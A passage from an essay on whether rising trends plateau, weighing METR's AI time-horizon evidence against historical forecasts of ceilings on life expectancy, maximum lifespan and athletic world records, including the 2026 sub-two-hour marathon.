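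METR's original plot ended with Mythos Preview, so later evidence must come from other tests. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with automatically checkable results. Its observations date from 23 September, well after the two curves separate. But they rest mainly on one task, a budget-limited race to train a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. They indicate that progress continued but don't measure how much.

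In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. This is fairly strong evidence that there was no plateau by November on tasks with checkable answers.

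Models have done poorly on some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There was some improvement on evaluation design, where newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so a plateau there could go unnoticed for longer.

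Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the exponential itself is misleading, because models do far worse on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, his figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating benchmark results gives 26.7 hours. A gap this large is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that a model can take over. But it isn't evidence of a plateau, because horizons on real work can be far shorter and still grow just as fast.

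Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But four months is a short time, and the success rate on real work may have a ceiling below 100%. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 75% of requests and would have no 80% horizon.

*METR Time Horizons* expects growth in time horizons to fall back to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. Naming a cause makes the forecast easier to defend. The essay puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If it is right, horizons would keep rising, but their doubling time should lengthen from under four months to seven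 or eight.

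## How past ceilings and straight lines fared: life expectancy and sports records

The data on AI time horizons cover only a few years. Records of life expectancy and sport go back much further, and for decades people have published predicted ceilings for both, so we can now check many of those forecasts against what happened.

The definition of life expectancy sets no maximum. A race time can't fall below zero, but that doesn't help predict how fast anyone will ever run. A ceiling on life expectancy or athletic performance therefore has to come from the data or from a mechanism, as it does for time horizons.

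### Ceilings on life expectancy

Period life expectancy is the average age at which people would die if one calendar year's death rates applied throughout their lives. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel (2002) identified the highest national figure for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. This record rose from just over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. A straight line rising 0.243 years, or about three months, per year accounted for 99.2% of the variation. The record for men rose slightly more slowly, by 0.222 years per year.

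Throughout the twentieth century, experts repeatedly said that life expectancy was near its limit. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach. These rates implied a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years for both sexes, when the US figure was about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where life expectancy among non-Maori women had already been 65.93 years in 1921.

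In 1990 Jay Olshansky and two colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. According to Oeppen and Vaupel, the ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 lasted five years on average.

The average may make the ceilings look somewhat worse than they were, because the 1990 cut-off excludes later ones that the record had not yet exceeded. The record for women in the leading country is also not a fair test of every ceiling. For example, figures for Japanese women cannot refute the upper limit of 72.1 years that demographers set in 1947 for native white American men in 2000. *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), a volume from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency in which Oeppen and Vaupel extended their argument, mentions this limit.

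But Dublin's ceiling failed by any standard. Life expectancy for both sexes in the United States later reached 79.2 years, according to Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2021), in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*

Dublin's ceiling assumed there would be no "radical innovations", and Olshansky's group made an exception to theirs for major advances in controlling ageing. Dublin could reasonably have invoked his exception, since antibiotics came into wide use in the 1940s, but Olshansky's group could not invoke theirs because nobody had learned to slow ageing by 1996.

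Official forecasters were also too cautious. The Swedish volume cites a review of forecasts from 13 European Union countries in the early and mid-1990s. All 13 assumed that progress would slow, and 10 assumed that life expectancy would reach a limit by a set date and stop rising. Japan's official 1997 forecast put life expectancy in 2050 at 82.95 years for both sexes combined. Japan had already reached 84.5 by the time Spijker and colleagues wrote, about three decades before 2050.

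Oeppen said in the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* that there must be a ceiling somewhere, but "we're nowhere near it".

### The line bends

Oeppen and Vaupel recommended basing forecasts on the long-term trend. If the line continued, record life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades, or around 2062. On that path, life expectancy for Japanese women should have reached about 90 by 2019, but figures from Spijker and colleagues imply that it had only just passed 87.

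The line was therefore two to three years too high after less than two decades. This error is much smaller than those of the ceilings, but it matters for predicting when the record will reach 100. At the pace of 2009–2019, that would not happen until about 2104, four decades later than on the original line.

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, had already argued that the line was really several segments with different slopes. They extended the series back to 1750 and questioned some of the data. Norway's registers had missed deaths between 1840 and 1860. The non-Maori population of New Zealand between 1875 and 1925 was small and consisted of immigrants who were unusually healthy and well off. (The 1921 figure that broke Dublin's ceiling before he published it is one of these doubtful readings.)

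The table's earlier slopes come from *Espérance de vie* (2010), a shorter version of their argument, and the later ones come from Spijker and colleagues. The first of the later periods overlaps slightly with the period before it.

| Period | Gain in record female life expectancy, in years per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1790 | 0.005 |
| 1790–1885 | 0.11 |
| 1870–1960 | 0.31 |
| 1960–2009 | 0.23 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.15 |

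This roughly matches a sigmoid, in which growth speeds up and then slows. The demographer Ronald Lee had expected a tilted S before he saw the straight line, as he explains in the Swedish volume. He fitted a cubic curve to Oeppen and Vaupel's own data. In that fit, the pace for women more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then fell substantially. A 25-year moving average was less clear, and Lee thought a case could be made for either a line or a curve. The slowdown was easier to see for men, whose record rose by 0.26 years per year from 1900 to 1950 and by 0.15 from 1950 to 2000.

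A straight line can account for 99.2% of the variation in a record that bends this much because the record rose by about 40 years with little noise, and almost any smooth rise of that size gives a high percentage. Splitting the line into segments risks overfitting, because extra segments always improve the fit, and the last one covers only ten years.

The slopes in the table are much stronger evidence of a slowdown than of any particular ceiling. If the pace falls in a straight line as the record rises, as it does when a series approaches its ceiling exponentially, the last two slopes imply that the record will level off at about 98 or 99. But if the last slope were 0.18 instead of 0.15, the same calculation would give about 110.

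The slowdown also has a plausible mechanism. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, the English version of Vallin and Meslé's shorter article, attributes the fastest gains to the fight against infectious diseases, and the slower gains since to progress against heart disease and strokes. Oeppen and Vaupel described the same change in causes but took it as a reason for optimism. Most gains before 1950 came from lower death rates at younger ages. In the second half of the century, they came increasingly from lower death rates among people over 65, and a Japanese woman's chance of surviving from 65 to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

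So the record is a composite, like an average of tests that reach their ceilings at different times. It stayed nearly straight because progress against one group of causes of death sped up as progress against another ran out. Lee and another contributor to the Swedish volume note that individual countries could not keep up with the line for long, and that a leading country's trend tended to bend downwards. The record kept rising only because other countries overtook the leader.

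Life expectancy could keep rising at the old pace. According to Oeppen and Vaupel's chapter, if death rates at all ages fall by N% a year in a country where people already live long, life expectancy rises by about N years per decade. Keeping to the line would therefore require death rates to fall by about 2.4% a year. The gains of 2009–2019 correspond to a fall of about 1.5% a year.

### People born since 1939

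The period figure of about 87 for 2019 is not a forecast for girls born in Japan that year, because death rates will change before they grow old. Cohort life expectancy is how long the people born in a given year actually live on average, so nobody can calculate it exactly until they have all died. In an example from France's demographic institute, INED (2025), which assumes a maximum age of 105, an estimate made in 2025 required projecting about 20 more years of death rates for people born in 1940 and 80 for people born in 2000.

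Cohort life expectancy rose faster than period life expectancy in the early twentieth century because death rates kept falling as each cohort aged. It rose from 62 years for people born in 1900 to about 80 for those born in 1938, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Cohort Life Expectancy is no Longer Rising as Quickly* (2025).

That release summarises *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), which used six methods to forecast the remaining death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, cohort life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. A straight line at that pace reaches 100 for people born in 1980. The six methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37–52%,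 and forecast a life expectancy below 100 for every cohort.

This milestone of 100 is the average lifespan of people born in 1980, most of whom would die around 2080 if they lived to 100 on average. It is easy to confuse with Oeppen and Vaupel's, which was based on death rates in a single calendar year, around 2062.

These results are partly forecasts, but the part that matters most has already happened. For Switzerland, Andrade and colleagues divided the average gain per birth year by the ages at which mortality had improved:

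| Ages | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Over 20 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Young children account for 54% of the slowdown, and everyone up to age 20 accounts for 70%. All the cohorts had already passed through these ages, so these figures come from observed data. A child death rate can't fall below zero, so this component of life expectancy behaves like a bounded index that has almost reached its limit.

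Returning the total to 0.52 would require a gain of 0.44 years per birth year at ages over 20, which is twice the gain for people born from 1900 to 1938 and more than three times the forecast. When the researchers doubled the forecast pace of mortality decline at every age, the total rose only to 0.32.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. Andrade and colleagues backtested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose life expectancy they already knew. CP-splines missed by an average of only 0.36 years, while the widely used Lee–Carter method was 2.37 years too low. For people born in the following 20 years, the Lee–Carter forecast is about 3 years below the straight line, so a repeat of its past error would explain 79% of that gap. For CP-splines, the figure is 13%. The CP-splines forecast is therefore better evidence for a slowdown, and it also shows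 the smallest slowdown, 37%.

All six methods still have cohort life expectancy rising for everyone born up to 2000, so the study doesn't support a plateau.

### The oldest age at death

Average lifespans could keep rising for a long time even if there were a fixed limit on how long anyone can live. In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that such a limit exists, at no more than 125 years. Part of their evidence was that the highest age at death reported each year seemed to have stopped rising in the mid-1990s.

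Newman and Easteal (2017) reanalysed the data in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* and found that, although the pooled sample covered four countries, the database had no records for France or the United States after 2003. In 2007, those two countries had 62% of all living people verified to be 110 or older. The maximum of a small sample tends to be lower than that of a large one, so losing most of these people could make the trend appear to turn downward. Even with this problem, the decline from 1995 to 2006 was not statistically significant.

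A second database did show a significant decline after 1995 (p = 0.03), but this result depended on one person, Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 aged 122. Without her, the p-value was 0.9. An extreme record near the start of a short series makes almost any later values look like a decline.

This doesn't refute a plateau, because a series on a plateau should have no significant trend. Newman and Easteal have better evidence in the ages of the second-oldest, third-oldest and lower-ranked people to die each year. These ages depend less on a single extraordinary life, and they rose after 1995.

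Their own estimate of the limit is weaker. The chance of dying within a year rises roughly exponentially with age, so they extended a straight line through its logarithm to the age at which death would be certain. This gave limits above 125 for some historical periods. But the method extrapolates far beyond the ages at which many people can be observed, and they advise caution. The dispute leaves little reason to believe that a plateau began in 1995, but it doesn't provide much basis for estimating the real limit.

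### World records near their limits

Sports records offer many more series. For *The Citius End* (2008), Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues collected 3,263 world records from 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007. For each event they fitted a curve in which the gap to a final limit shrinks exponentially. When a new record no longer fitted well, they started another curve, and they used about two and a half curves per event on average. The fits were close, with an average adjusted R² of 0.91.

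They concluded that records stood at 75% of their asymptotes in 1896 and had reached 99% by 2007. If conditions stayed the same, half of all records would be within 0.05% of their asymptotes by 2027.

The 99% figure is less informative than it sounds, because the asymptotes had an average margin of error of ±2.28%, more than twice the 1% that supposedly remained. The credibility interval for the 2027 date ran from 2002 to 2120. The close fit also results partly from the method, because each curve had only about nine records to fit on average, and the algorithm could start a new curve after as few as three. Each new curve shows that the previous one had stopped describing the event, so relying on the last curve's limit means assuming that no new curve will be needed.

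Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games*, estimated limits by a different method. He measured each winner's progress as a share of the gap between the previous winning performance and an unknown limit:

improvement = (previous gap − new gap) / previous gap

He then chose the limit that made these improvements fit a bell curve best. On average, athletics winners closed about 5% of the gap at each Games, and swimmers about 10%.

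For the men's 100 metres, the best limit was 8.28 seconds and the average improvement was 4% of the remaining gap. Usain Bolt won in 9.69 in 2008, 1.41 seconds above that limit. Closing 4% of the gap gives a forecast of 9.63 for 2012, which is what he ran. The match is not evidence for the 8.28 limit, because a limit of 9.00 with an improvement of about 9% would have given the same forecast.

Radicchi's test leaves a wide range of possible limits. In the men's 400 metres, it could not reject any limit between 31.03 and 43.09 seconds at the 5% significance level.

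### Published limits and current records

The table compares Radicchi's limits with recent records and with those that stood at the end of 2007, when Berthelot and colleagues' data ended. The recent track records are as of November 2024 and come from Yinger's *World-record envelopes* (2026). Sabastian Sawe set the marathon record and Armand Duplantis set the pole vault record in 2026, and both come from World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026).

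| Event | Record at end of 2007 | Recent record | Improvement | Radicchi's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 100 m | 9.74 s | 9.58 s | 1.6% | 8.28 s |
| Men's 400 m | 43.18 s | 43.03 s | 0.3% | 41.62 s |
| Men's 10,000 m | 26:17.5 | 26:11.0 | 0.4% | 25:39 |
| Men's marathon | 2:04:26 | 1:59:30 | 4.0% | 1:36:11 |
| Men's pole vault | 6.14 m | 6.31 m | 2.8% | 6.87 m |
| Women's 100 m | 10.49 s | 10.49 s | none | 9.72 s |

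The fact that nobody has passed any of Radicchi's limits is very weak evidence that they are right. If winners close 5% of the remaining gap to a limit at each Games, halving the gap takes about 54 years. A limit that far away would stay unbroken for generations even if it were much too generous. Dublin's ceiling failed quickly because he set it so close to the life expectancy of his day.

One of Radicchi's limits is almost certainly wrong. A marathon in 1:36:11 would mean running each 10,000 metres in less than 23 minutes, but his limit for a single 10,000-metre race is more than 25 minutes. He acknowledges the inconsistency and says his estimates need more data. At the pace of his 10,000-metre limit, a marathon would take about 1:48:14. That is very close to a limit he also cites, the 1:48:26 that Péronnet and Thibault calculated in 1989 from a model of human physiology. Sawe's record is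 still 11 minutes slower than either time.

Berthelot and colleagues made a riskier claim when they estimated that the average record in 2007 was at 99% of its limit. If that had been true of the marathon record, the limit would have been about 2:03:11. Sawe ran more than three and a half minutes faster. He also beat 2:00:23, the approximate limit after allowing for the average margin of error. Berthelot and colleagues estimated a separate limit for each event, so his time doesn't disprove their marathon figure, but it shows that an event could have far more than 1% left to gain.

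In the men's 400 and 10,000 metres, by contrast, the records have improved by less than half a percent since 2007. The women's 100-metre record has not improved at all, which is consistent with Berthelot and colleagues' suggestion that nobody might challenge it again.

### The two-hour marathon

Sawe ran the first record-eligible marathon under two hours in London on 26 April 2026. His time of 1:59:30 beat the previous record by 65 seconds. Eliud Kipchoge had run under two hours in 2019, but in a staged event that didn't qualify. Athletics Podium's *Majors 2026 Review* (2026) shows that Sawe's record stood for the rest of the season. The fastest winning time in the later major marathons was 2:01:09, in Chicago.

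Radicchi expected that no Olympic champion would run under two hours until probably after 2030. The London result came earlier, but it doesn't settle that forecast. Olympic marathons have no pacemakers and often take place in summer heat, so their winners are usually slower than the record.

Three men beat the old record in London, including Yomif Kejelcha, who was running his first marathon. This suggests that something they shared helped, such as the weather, the pace of the race, their shoes or their nutrition. Racing shoes with thick, springy foam and a stiff plate have spread since about 2017. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* (2026) asks how much of Sawe's run was due to technology and sports science, and describes a nutrition company's scientist collecting data on leading runners in Kenya. A fitted asymptote does not account for changes in conditions such as new equipment.

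Doping can also create a false plateau in sports records. Berthelot and colleagues note that athletes suspected or later convicted of doping hold some of the final records. If drugs helped to set a record and testing then improved, the record could stand for decades while clean athletes kept getting faster, so the plateau would be a poor guide to the limits of the human body. Doping is still a problem in marathon running. In 2026 the first woman across the line in Sydney lost her victory after testing positive for the blood-boosting drug EPO.

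Straight-line forecasts have also done poorly in sport. In 2004 Tatem and colleagues fitted straight lines to the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and extended them to forecast that women would overtake men in 2156. Radicchi calls this model unrealistic, and his own predicted limits keep women permanently slower than men. According to Yinger's figures, the women's record did not improve in the two decades after the forecast, while the men's fell to 9.58 seconds. A falling line also eventually reaches zero seconds, which is as impossible as a literacy rate above 100%.

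### Lists of failed forecasts

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes solar power forecasts and birth-rate projections that kept levelling off too soon. Like the cases above, these might suggest that predicted plateaus nearly always fail.

The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts, published in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, are partly defensible because the agency presents them as scenarios that depend on government policy. Dublin's ceiling was similarly conditional. But a conditional forecast is of little use if its condition keeps failing, and readers tend to treat it as a prediction anyway.

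We can't use Alexander's mock hall of fame to estimate how often plateau forecasts fail, because he chose its members for having failed. Correct forecasts also get little attention, because nothing surprising happens when a ceiling holds. Suppose people make 100 plateau forecasts and half are right. If writers later remember 40 of the 50 failures and only 5 of the 50 successes, 89% of the forecasts that readers hear about will have been wrong.

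The failures are also far from independent. If ten successive projections of one country's birth rate flatten too early, they are closer to one repeated mistake than to ten separate ones. The life-expectancy ceilings likewise all concerned the same long rise, so anyone who set a ceiling just above the current level at any time in the twentieth century would have been wrong. The number of failed ceilings mainly reflects how long that rise lasted and how slowly experts learned from it.

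A plateau forecast can also look wrong for years before the plateau arrives. Alexander mentions that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened, although those of Colombia and Chile are still falling. If South Korea's has flattened, the earlier projections got the general shape right but the date and level wrong.

Correct forecasts are harder to find, but Olshansky and two colleagues seem to have made one in 2001. They argued that future gains in life expectancy could not match past ones, because a population can make the gains from saving infants and children only once. Oeppen and Vaupel's chapter dismissed this, pointing to the straight line. Since then the record has risen more slowly, and Andrade and colleagues have traced most of the slowdown between cohorts to the ages up to 20. The 2001 forecast of a slowdown was more modest than Olshansky's mistaken 1990 forecast of a ceiling, and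 it was based on a better mechanism.

The forecast that the women's 100-metre record would last also succeeded, though it was an easier one. The record was already 20 years old in 2008, so even the duration rule would have given it a 56% chance of lasting the 16 years to 2024.

The airspeed record did plateau, but it is less useful as an example of successful forecasting, because Alexander gives no example of anyone who predicted it. A prediction would count only if it was published before the record stopped rising.

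These cases justify assigning a low probability to a predicted ceiling just above the current level of a steadily rising series when the only argument for it is that further progress is hard to imagine. They do not give a percentage that a forecaster could apply to a new plateau prediction. Forecasts of slower growth have done better, especially where one component of the index had little room left to improve. Limits as distant as Radicchi's have not been broken, but so far there has been little chance of that.

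A proper base rate would need a list of forecasts compiled before the results were known. Berthelot and colleagues published one in 2008, with a limit and a date for each of 125 events. Anyone could check how many of those limits today's records have passed. The result would apply mainly to sports records, and all 125 forecasts came from one method, but nobody chose them because they had failed.
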